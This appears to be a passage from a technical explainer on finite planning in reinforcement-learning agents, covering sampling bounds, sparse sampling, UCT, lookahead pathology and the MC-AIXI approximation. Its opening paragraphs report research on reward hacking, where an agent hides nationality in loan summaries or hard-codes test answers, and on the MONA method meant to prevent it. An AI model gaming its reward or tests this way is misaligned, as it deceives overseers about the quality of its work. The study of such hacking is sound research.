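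The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't guarantee that it will be safer, or even that it will earn less reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent with a horizon of 1 earns a total of 91 and one with a horizon of 2 earns −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack because that step happens to give a high immediate reward. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation for a hack, which seems right, but a short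 horizon still doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on where the approval comes from. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, while one trained with MONA never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these agents never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

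This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also ran most configurations only once.

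## Search depth and sample count: how finite planning picks an action

Expectimax is too slow for all but short horizons, so practical planners use a model to sample some of the possible futures and choose the action that does best in them. The choice depends on the number of sampled futures, called simulations, and on the search depth, which is the number of steps ahead that the planner explicitly branches before it relies on an estimate.

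### Comparing two actions

Suppose one action has an average return of 0.6 and another 0.5, and every return lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know these averages, so it simulates each action $n$ times and picks the one with the higher sample average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to fall from the true mean. For two actions whose means differ by $\Delta = 0.1$, it gives

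$$P(\text{the agent picks the worse action}) \le e^{-n\Delta^2} = e^{-0.01\,n}.$$

Suppose a planner estimates the values of two actions by averaging independent sampled returns between 0 and 1, and the true values differ by 0.1. With 100 samples of each action, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of picking the worse action to at most 37%. About 300 samples of each bring that bound under 5%. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the values, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 30,000 samples of each action to reach the same 5% bound.

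The inequality holds for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1, so the actual error rate is often lower than the bound. If each return is either 0 or 1, an agent that takes 300 samples of each action picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time.

When two actions differ little in value, the agent has trouble telling which is better, but it also loses little by choosing the wrong one. With a gap of 0.01 and 300 tosses each, it picks the worse action about 40% of the time and loses only 0.004 on average. A planner can therefore be near-optimal in value and still choose different actions on different runs.

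### The chosen action looks better than it is

Suppose there are ten actions, all worth exactly 0.5, and the agent estimates each from 100 simulated coin tosses. The highest of the ten estimates is about 0.58 on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the agent picks the action that was luckiest in the simulations, so its estimate for that action is too high on average. This error, called maximisation bias, grows with the number of actions and shrinks with the number of samples. With 10,000 tosses per action, the highest estimate averages about 0.51.

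The bias can affect the decision when it raises some options more than others. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 0.55 or go through a door and then choose among the ten actions. With 100 tosses per action, at least one of the ten looks better than 0.55 about 80% of the time, so the agent mistakenly goes through the door. With 1,000 tosses per action and the same model and goal, it makes this mistake less than 1% of the time.

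### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, extend sampling to decisions with many steps. Their planner needs only a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The planner follows the expectimax recursion but replaces the exact average over outcomes with an average over $C$ samples:

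$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s'_i) \Bigr], \qquad \hat V_0 = 0.$$

From the current state, the planner calls the simulator $C$ times for each action. It estimates the value of every sampled next state in the same way, with one fewer step left, until it reaches depth $H$. Then it takes the action with the highest estimate and builds a new tree from the state it reaches.

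With $k$ actions, $C$ samples per action and search depth $H$, each decision takes time of order $(kC)^H$. The number of states doesn't appear, so for the same $k$, $C$ and $H$, the planner takes as long in a problem with ten states as in backgammon, which has $10^{20}$. A few samples reveal little about which of the many possible next states will occur, but the planner needs only their average value. As in Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy of that average depends on the range of the values and not on the number of states.

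Kearns and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, we can choose the sample count $C$ and depth $H$ so that the policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no return exceeds 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 in this case, their formulas set the depth to 79 and the sample count to about 55 billion per action at every node, which comes to roughly $10^{872}$ operations per decision. Taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root, or $10^{436}$ operations.

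For some problems, any planner that relies only on a simulator needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with search depth. Kearns and colleagues describe a binary tree of depth $H$ in which one randomly chosen leaf gives the only reward. Finding that leaf takes on the order of $2^H$ calls. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $H$ is about 44 and the search takes about $10^{13}$ calls. Faster planning is possible only if the problem has structure that the planner can use.

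In practice, the planner has to divide a fixed budget between depth and samples. With two actions and a budget of a million leaves, the options include the following.

| Search depth | Samples per action at each node |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 19 | 1 |

At depth 2, the planner can distinguish actions whose values differ by 0.1, but it ignores everything after the second step. Searching to depth 19 covers many more steps, but makes its value estimates almost uninformative. This tradeoff is why Jiang and colleagues found that an intermediate depth worked best for a fixed number of samples.

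Maximisation bias makes the deep, thin tree worse. Suppose the agent makes three choices between two actions, then receives a reward of 1 for heads or 0 for tails from a fair coin toss that its choices don't affect. Every policy is worth 0.5. With $C = 1$, the planner samples eight tosses and takes a maximum at each level, so it estimates the value as 1 if any toss lands heads, which happens 255 times out of 256. With $C = 100$, the estimate falls to about 0.53, but the tree has eight million leaves.

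A planner with a rough estimate of the value function can use it at the leaves instead of zero, as in the recursion in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025). The agent's choice then also depends on the quality of the estimate.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling uses as much computation on hopeless actions as on promising ones. A planner that could rule out half the actions at every level would do only $2^{-D}$ of the work at depth $D$, or about a millionth at depth 20. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that allocated its samples adaptively, but whose running time still grew as $(kN)^H$ for $N$ samples per node.

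*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) proposed UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search method. Such methods build the tree one simulation at a time, and each simulation has four phases.

1. Selection: starting from the current state, follow the tree downwards and choose an action at each node by the formula below.
2. Expansion: on reaching a state that isn't in the tree yet, add it as a new node.
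3. Simulation: estimate the new node's value, usually by playing on with a simple rollout policy, such as random actions, until the end.
4. Backup: add the result to the running average of every node on the path and increase their visit counts by one.

Many people call the third phase the rollout, because "simulation" can also mean a complete pass through all four phases. UCT is an anytime algorithm because the agent can stop whenever the budget runs out and take the action with the highest average return at the root.

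At a node $s$ with $n(s)$ visits, UCT selects the action that maximises

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average return after action $a$ so far and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times UCT has tried it. The square root is a bonus for actions with few visits. This is the UCB rule, short for upper confidence bound, and it comes from bandit problems like the coin game. If returns were independent draws from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1, then with $c = \sqrt 2$ an action's true value would exceed its score with probability at most $n(s)^{-4}$, by Hoeffding's inequality.

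Suppose a node has 100 visits, of which 80 went to action 1, with an average of 0.6, and 20 to action 2, with an average of 0.5. UCT adds bonuses of $0.24c$ and $0.48c$ to these averages and selects the action with the higher score. The scores are equal at $c \approx 0.42$, so UCT selects action 1 if $c$ is smaller and action 2 if it is larger.

The exploration constant $c$ also determines the shape of the tree. A thousand simulations add about a thousand nodes. If $c$ is very large, UCT spreads its visits almost evenly, and with two actions in a deterministic problem the tree is about ten levels deep everywhere. If $c$ is close to zero, UCT keeps following whatever looked good early on, which can build a much deeper and narrower tree, but it may never return to an action whose first result was unlucky. Two agents with the same model, goal and number of simulations can therefore examine different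 futures and choose different actions if their values of $c$ differ.

Sparse sampling passes the highest estimated action value up the tree, which tends to bias its estimates upward. UCT instead averages returns, including those from exploratory actions, which tends to pull its estimates down. This downward bias fades as the search concentrates on the best action.

### What consistency leaves out

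An algorithm is consistent if its answer becomes correct as its data grows to infinity. Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers problems with a finite horizon $D$ and rewards between 0 and 1, when the algorithm's exploration bonus is multiplied by $D$. As the number of simulations $n$ grows, the expected error in the current state's value shrinks in proportion to $\ln n / n$, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero at a polynomial rate.

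A polynomial rate sounds fast, but the exponent can be tiny. Their bound on the probability of a wrong choice is proportional to

$$n^{-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best action and the next best, and $\rho$ is a positive constant that they don't specify. For a gap of 0.1, the exponent is about $-0.000004\rho$. Even if $\rho$ were 1, halving the bound would take about $10^{78{,}000}$ times as many simulations. The theorem is no help in choosing between a thousand simulations and a million.

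Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, also point out that one step of the proof requires a form of independence that doesn't hold, because the returns at a node depend on what UCT selects further down the tree, and those selections depend on earlier returns. They repair the result by changing the bonus to one proportional to $n(s)^{1/4}/n(s,a)^{1/2}$, which makes UCT explore more. After a million visits to a node, $n(s)^{1/4}$ is about 32, compared with 3.7 for the original $\sqrt{\ln n(s)}$.

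According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), this repaired proof covers deterministic environments. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends its bounds to environments with random transitions. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves a polynomial rate for a related algorithm in continuous problems. The guarantee therefore applies to modified versions of the algorithm, and anyone who cites it should check which bonus their planner uses.

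### A tree that defeats UCT

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructed a problem in which UCT takes extremely long to find the best action. The agent makes up to $D$ choices between continuing and stopping. With $D = 16$, stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 15/16, stopping at the second gives 14/16, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 16 times gives 1. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the 2007 proof.

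Until UCT has reached the end once, continuing always looks at least 1/16 worse than stopping, so UCT continues only when the bonus makes up the difference. If $m_d$ is the number of simulations that have continued at least $d$ times, this requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}} \ge \frac1D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge e^{m_d/(2D^2)}.$$

The number of visits to each node must be exponential in the number of visits to the next one, so the requirement compounds with depth. For depth $D = 16$, Orseau and Munos's formula gives at least $e^{32}$ simulations, about 80 trillion, before UCT first reaches the reward of 1, although a complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 leaves. For $D = 20$, the formula has four nested exponentials.

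In this problem UCT loses only 1/16 by stopping at once, so its choice is nearly optimal. But if we halve all the stopping rewards at depth 20, UCT loses more than half of the available reward, and by the same argument, it would still need more simulations than any computer could run to avoid that loss.

Coquelin and Munos explain that UCT's exploration bonus is too small for the error in its estimates. The bonus would give a true upper bound if an action's returns came from a fixed distribution, but early returns are a poor guide to the action's value once the agent has learned how to continue. They propose a larger bonus near the root, which limits the damage to ordinary exponential growth in $D$. However, the modified planner samples both actions almost equally for a very long time, even when one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

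Orseau and Munos prove a similar result for the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, when it starts with no preference between the two actions. With an exploration constant of 4, the rule needs at least $2^{256}$ simulations at depth 20. They note that these bounds wouldn't apply to a planner that, in a deterministic problem, never revisits a finished leaf.

Such worst cases don't show how UCT performs in ordinary problems. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that they don't explain its success in Go with a limited number of simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees in which each move adds to or subtracts from a running score. The number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves, similar to alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. These trees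 are easier for UCT than the worst cases because points gained early still count in the final score.

UCB may not be the right rule for planning. It was designed for bandit problems, where every bad pull loses real reward, whereas a bad simulation only uses up computation. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best version of Monte Carlo tree search for an agent that plans one decision at a time.

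### Why the rollout policy matters

The consistency theorem doesn't depend on the rollout policy. Each rollout gives a new node its first estimate, which makes up a thousandth of the node's average after a thousand visits. The influence of the rollouts disappears as the tree grows to cover the whole horizon.

At any practical number of simulations, many nodes at the edge of the search tree are new, and their values come entirely from rollouts. Suppose action A gives a guaranteed reward of 0.4, and action B leads to ten more two-way choices, with a reward of 1 for one sequence and 0 for all others. Random rollouts after B succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the agent prefers A unless its tree grows along the right sequence. If the rollout policy instead makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of rollouts succeed and the agent prefers B almost immediately, although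 both planners converge to B with enough simulations.

Plain Monte Carlo planning, which chooses actions at random throughout each simulation, never converges to B. It estimates B's value under random play, which is about 0.001, and more samples only make this estimate more precise. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments, this method levelled off at a significant failure rate while UCT kept improving.

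Rollouts also continue to affect the value estimate at the root if the search depth is fixed. Shah and colleagues show that if the leaf estimates are wrong by up to $\varepsilon_0$, the error at the root after $n$ simulations is at most $\delta\varepsilon_0$ plus a term that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The factor $\delta$ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree, but more simulations do not reduce it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, an error ten steps from the root is reduced only to about 35% of its size.

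### When deeper search makes worse decisions

In the three-step problem from the MONA paper, looking two steps ahead led to a worse choice than looking one step ahead. In some games, every extra level of search makes decisions worse.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that infinitely many game trees exhibit lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper makes the decision more and more random. He studied minimax, the two-player counterpart of expectimax. Minimax assumes that the opponent picks the worst move for the agent. At the chosen depth, it uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning, then passes the estimates up the tree. Nau (1983) describes the pathology as holding for a wide class of evaluation functions.

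We can reproduce it with a small calculation for a game in which every position has two moves. From a won position, one move keeps the win and the other loses it. From a lost position, both moves lose. The evaluation function correctly classifies each position as won or lost 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The agent starts in a won position, searches to a given depth and chooses at random if both moves get the same value.

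| Search depth | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 64% |

This happens because errors combine. The planner recognizes a lost position only if it judges both of the opponent's winning replies correctly, so one extra level of search raises the error rate for lost positions from 10% to 19%. The error rate for won positions also grows with depth, and the planner's choice approaches random.

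Now suppose that only the first move is critical, and afterwards every move from a won position keeps the win. A won position then looks lost only if the planner misjudges both moves, which happens 1% of the time. At depth 5, the chance of choosing correctly rises to 99.7%, compared with 73% in the first game, even though the evaluation function is equally accurate in both.

This fits the most common explanation of why deeper search usually helps in real games, which is that nearby positions depend on each other. For example, a chess player who is a queen ahead will still be winning after most sensible moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts that many researchers reached this conclusion, while others found that a realistic model of evaluation errors may be enough to remove the pathology. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought several explanations together in *When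 is it better not to look ahead?* (2010) and found that pathology is strongest when there are many moves per position, nearby positions have unrelated values and the evaluation function can return only a few different values.

Pathology is rare, but it does occur. Nau and colleagues also experimented with two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, and concluded that pathology is more common than people had thought. *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem in pathfinding, which involves no opponent.

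### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tests whether UCT has the same problem. It uses generated games in which every position is a win for one of the players. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, which the paper calls the critical rate (here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). At a critical rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at 1, only one does. The first game in the calculation above has a critical rate of 1.

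For each combination of settings, the experiments used 500 generated games up to 50 moves deep and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. Instead of using rollouts, UCT drew the value of each new position at random from evaluations that the chess program Stockfish had given to won or lost positions. The share of correct first moves at each budget was then divided by the share at 10 simulations, so a ratio below 1 means that UCT chose correctly less often with the extra search.

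At a critical rate of 1, UCT got worse with more search for every exploration constant, number of moves and type of evaluation tested. At 0.9, this effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax also got worse with more search in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that more search can worsen UCT's choices even if it is given the true value of every position it visits. This happens at a critical rate of 1, provided that the exploration constant is large enough to make UCT search breadth-first. With two moves per position, all positions one move after the correct choice are wins for the agent, compared with 50% after the wrong choice. After three moves, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and after five they are 69% and 66%. UCT averages over everything it has visited, so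 the averages for the two choices differ clearly in a small tree but much less in a large one, where most nodes lie at depths at which the difference has almost vanished.

The theorem requires an unrealistic exploration constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations. In their experiments, however, pathology often appeared at much lower values.

Chess positions resemble these games more than we might expect. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to estimate the critical rates of chess positions, and 40–50% of them were above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate close to 0 or 1. These estimates don't show that UCT plays chess worse with more simulations, because the synthetic games keep one critical rate throughout and draw each evaluation separately. UCT showed few signs of pathology in the older games with independent leaf values, although memory limits kept those games small. Nguyen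 and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in real applications.

These results are compatible with consistency. The games end after 50 moves, so a consistent version of UCT would eventually find the winning move, but with two moves per position, a game can go about $10^{15}$ ways. The theorem describes what happens as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and an algorithm that satisfies it can still do worse with 10,000 simulations than with 100.

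The planner also cannot keep its best answer so far, as the mail sorter did, because the sorter's designer knew how accurate each network was. A planner that changes its choice between 100 and 10,000 simulations has only its own estimates for judging which choice was better. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's performance against its search budget in the intended application before deploying it widely.

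## A worked agent with its limits stated: the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), or MC-AIXI for short, an agent based on AIXI. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, they published the limits it ran under and plotted its performance against its search budget. Like AIXI, MC-AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of models and chooses actions by looking ahead. They replaced each incomputable part of AIXI with one that an ordinary workstation can run, and each replacement limits the agent in a different way.

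### From all programs to suffix trees

AIXI predicts with every possible program. MC-AIXI uses only prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. To make a prediction, we start with the most recent bit, follow the matching branch, and continue backwards through the history until we reach a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In one small example, a history that ends in 10 leads to a leaf with probability 0.3.

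These probabilities come from counts. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones at a leaf, the probability of a 1 is $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$. A single 1 raises it from 1/2 to 3/4, compared with 2/3 under the formula in the coin game.

The agent averages over all trees of depth at most $D$, because the best tree isn't known in advance. Each tree has a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape, so simpler models count for more, as in AIXI.

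There are five such trees for $D=2$ and 458,330 for $D=5$. For $D=32$, their number has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting, a method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, calculates the exact average without listing them. It keeps one large tree with counts at every node $n$ and combines them from the leaves upwards:

$$P_n = \tfrac12 K_n + \tfrac12 P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

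$K_n$ is the probability of the bits seen at this node if one pair of counts covers them all. The other half represents the trees that split further here. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so an update takes $D+1$ steps.

For example, let $D=1$ and suppose ten bits alternate between 0 and 1. A tree that uses no earlier bits gives this sequence a probability of 0.00024, while a tree that uses the previous bit gives it 0.061, or 252 times as much. After these ten bits, the mixture's predictions come almost entirely from the second tree.

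FAC-CTW stands for factored action-conditional context tree weighting. "Factored" means that each bit of the observation and reward has its own context tree. "Action-conditional" means that the trees use the agent's actions to make predictions but don't predict the actions.

The depth $D$ is measured in bits, not steps. In the 1d maze, a row of four cells, each step takes 3 bits, so a depth of 32 covers about ten steps. In the Pacman test, each step takes 26 bits, and even a depth of 96 covers fewer than four.

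This limit excludes some very simple environments. Suppose a lever pays out on every 1,000th pull. A short program can count to 1,000, so AIXI would soon predict the payouts. A suffix tree 96 bits deep can learn only that about one pull in 1,000 pays out. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent performs poorly when no suffix tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and they consider it unable to handle real images or audio.

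### From expectimax to a set number of simulations

MC-AIXI plans with $\rho$UCT, a version of UCT in which each node is a history instead of a state. The model supplies the simulated observations and rewards. After each simulated step, the agent updates its context trees as if the step had happened, so its estimates include the benefit of what it would learn. It reverses these updates when the simulation ends. The agent chooses random actions beyond the search tree, up to the horizon $m$.

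In the cheese maze, a simulated mouse looks for cheese with four possible actions, 16 possible observations and a horizon of 8. Even without counting different rewards separately, the full expectimax tree has $(4 \times 16)^8$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, leaves. A machine that evaluates a billion leaves a second would need more than three days per move. MC-AIXI ran 500 simulations in half a second. So few were probably enough because many of the tree's branches can't occur in the actual maze, and a good model gives them very little probability.

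The work in one simulation grows in proportion to both $D$ and $m$, and also depends on the number of bits per observation and reward. In the cheese maze, 500 simulations take about 3.6 million node updates, plus a similar number to reverse them. The same number of simulations can take different amounts of computation in different tests. For example, a simulation in tic-tac-toe took almost four times as long as one in Tiger.

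### From optimal exploration to random actions

AIXI explores whenever its plans favour exploration, but MC-AIXI plans only a few steps ahead, so it would miss exploration whose benefits come later. Veness and colleagues therefore made it choose a random action with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$ at step $t$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly exploration fades and is not a discount factor. In the cheese maze, with $\varepsilon = 0.999$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, this probability was still 78% at step 2,500.

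"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" lists two main limitations of its agent. The agent uses a restricted class of models, and exploring optimally would take too much computation unless the planning horizon were unrealistically small.

### Settings and results

The agent used 500 simulations per action while learning. The researchers then turned off random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps, with different amounts of experience and search. They ran all experiments on a workstation with two quad-core 2.53 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. The last three columns of the table give the resources the agent needed for near-optimal performance.

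| Test | $D$ (bits) | $m$ (steps) | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4×4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
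| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of −6.5. If a second result agrees with the first, this rises to about 6.7. But in random rollouts the agent often opens a door without listening, for an average reward of −45, so it probably needs many simulations to detect the advantage of listening twice.

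"Near-optimal" describes only the agent's performance after learning. A random action in Tiger gives about −30 on average, because two of the three actions open a door. Over 25,000 learning steps, the agent takes about 9,100 random actions, which together lose about 276,000 points. In the test, it averaged 1.12 points per step, so it would need roughly 250,000 steps to make up this loss. AIXI's optimality claim covers reward from the agent's first step, so it would include the loss.

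### The same number of simulations with a different planner

Veness and colleagues also replaced $\rho$UCT with plain Monte Carlo planning, which builds no tree. Both planners used the same learned model, horizon, rollout policy and number of simulations.

In Extended Tiger, average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in biased rock-paper-scissors and by at most 0.03 in the other six tests.

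In Extended Tiger, unlike in Tiger, the agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door. The gold is worth 30. The simpler planner treats every action after the first as random, so it calculates that an agent that stands up will open either door with equal probability and receive −35 on average. Knowing where the tiger is doesn't improve this estimate. In the original Tiger, opening a door can be the first action, so the planner can use what it has heard. An agent that only listened would average −1 per step, so the simpler planner probably almost never stood up and opened a door.

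Of two agents that both use 25,000 simulations with a horizon of 4, one can therefore solve Extended Tiger while the other fails. Veness and colleagues suspect that the two planners did equally well in many tests because those tests depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

### Pacman, where the optimum is unknown

The researchers also tested the agent on a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts without knowing the layout. At each step, it received 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and visible ghosts. It used a context depth of 96 bits and a search horizon of 4 steps.

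The agent performed better with more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. This may be because its predictions used fewer than four past steps and it planned only four steps ahead.

These results show that the agent performs better with a larger compute budget, but not whether it is near-optimal, because nobody knows the best possible score in this game.

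### The theorem and the running agent

The paper's Theorem 3 concerns environments with three properties:

- **$n$-Markov:** the next observation and reward depend only on the current action and the last $n$ steps.
- **Stationary:** these probabilities don't change over time.
- **Ergodic:** some policy keeps returning to every possible sequence of $n$ steps, so no mistake is permanent.

According to the theorem, an agent that plans exactly for the rest of its life, using a mixture over a countable set of such environments, is self-optimising in every environment in the set.

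| | Agent in Theorem 3 | MC-AIXI in the cheese maze |
|---|---|---|
| Models | a countable set of environments that includes the true one | suffix trees that cover about eight steps |
| Horizon | the rest of its life | 8 steps |
| Planning | exact | 500 simulations |
| Exploration | follows from its plans | random actions while learning |
| Criterion | average reward over its whole life, as the lifespan grows | average reward over 5,000 steps after learning |

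Veness and colleagues say that the theorem and the consistency of $\rho$UCT support the claim that MC-AIXI is self-optimising in these environments, but they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem requires a countable set of models, while the formula for the leaf probabilities amounts to a mixture over a continuous range of values. They suggest replacing that range with a fine grid, which would make the set countable. The grid wouldn't address the short horizon or the limited number of simulations.

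Theorem 2 tells us more about finite runs. For any fixed policy, it limits the average squared error in the model's value estimates over $b$ steps to

$$\frac{2H^3 r_{\max}^2}{b}\sum_j\Bigl[\Gamma_j + L_j\bigl(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{b}{L_j}+1\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $H$ is the longest planning horizon and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The true environment has one suffix tree for each bit $j$ of the observation and reward, with $L_j$ leaves and a description of $\Gamma_j$ bits. The formula applies once $b$ is at least as large as every $L_j$.

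The cheese maze's rewards range from 0 to 20 once we shift them to avoid negative numbers. If nine trees with ten leaves each describe the maze and the horizon is 8, the theorem's upper limit on the squared error is over 80,000 after 2,500 steps, even though no squared error can exceed 25,600. The limit doesn't fall below 1 until several hundred million steps. The agent played near-optimally after 2,500 steps, so the evidence for its performance comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

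### Why implementers state the limits

Other researchers need an agent's settings to repeat its results. Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two earlier agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Active-LZ was fully specified, so they could check that their version reproduced its published results. U-Tree had no public reference implementation, and they had to choose its learning rate, exploration policy and several other settings themselves. Their table of settings for MC-AIXI omits $\rho$UCT's exploration constant, which affects the shape of the search tree, but they released their code.

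Readers also need the limits to know which policy the researchers tested. In the paper's pseudocode, $\rho$UCT searches until time runs out, so a faster computer would complete more simulations and might choose different actions. Fixing the number of simulations avoids this dependence on hardware, and the search time shows how long those simulations take on a particular machine.

Even then, the figure applies only to a particular model and test. Earlier in 2010, Veness, Ng and colleagues tested a version of the agent with a single context tree for all bits (*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*). It needed 10,000 simulations for approximately optimal play in Tiger and 3,000 in Kuhn poker, compared with 25,000 and 250 in the later paper. The earlier version also had twice as much experience in Tiger. A reader who saw only the simulation counts might conclude that Tiger had become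 harder and poker easier.

Stated limits also help separate model failures from search failures. In Extended Tiger, both planners used the same model, so the poor result must come from the search. The cause is less clear in Pacman, where Veness and colleagues report that the agent had not yet learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its model may not predict what happens when it catches a ghost, or the benefit may lie beyond its four-step horizon. The paper also lists no reward for eating a ghost, so chasing them may not be worthwhile. We could test whether the horizon is the cause by giving the same learned model a longer horizon and more simulations.

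The stated limits also help readers judge how far a run is from the conditions of a theorem. Active-LZ is provably asymptotically optimal in $n$-Markov environments, but in biased rock-paper-scissors its published results were still suboptimal after 100 million steps. The earlier version of MC-AIXI played optimally within a million. The comparison doesn't equalize computation per action, since MC-AIXI searches before each move and Active-LZ relies on stored estimates.

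### Later approximations

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still cites the 2010 work when it describes practical approximations of AIXI as a key area of interest.

*AIXIjs* (2017) presents a program that runs AIXI and several related agents in a web browser. The program also uses $\rho$UCT, with a set number of samples per action. Planning remains the main bottleneck because the same history never occurs twice, so the agent has to estimate values again at every step.

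Context tree weighting would learn too slowly for a demonstration, so AIXIjs uses models with more built-in knowledge. In the main model, the agent knows the layout of a maze and is uncertain only about which tile dispenses rewards. A 6×6 maze therefore has at most 36 candidate environments. If the agent also had to learn which tiles were walls, there would be about 70 billion possible layouts.

The optimality proof for BayesExp requires the agent to explore for a full effective horizon. The AIXIjs implementation of BayesExp replaces the effective horizon with the search horizon $m$, which is usually much shorter, so the proof doesn't cover that implementation.

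The assumed range of rewards can also change the policy, because $\rho$UCT divides its value estimates by this range before adding the exploration bonus. One agent in AIXIjs receives an unbounded reward that is higher for observations to which its model assigns a lower probability. The program assumes a maximum of 1,000, which has much the same effect as a larger exploration constant. *AIXIjs* suggests that this may explain some of the agent's suboptimal behaviour.

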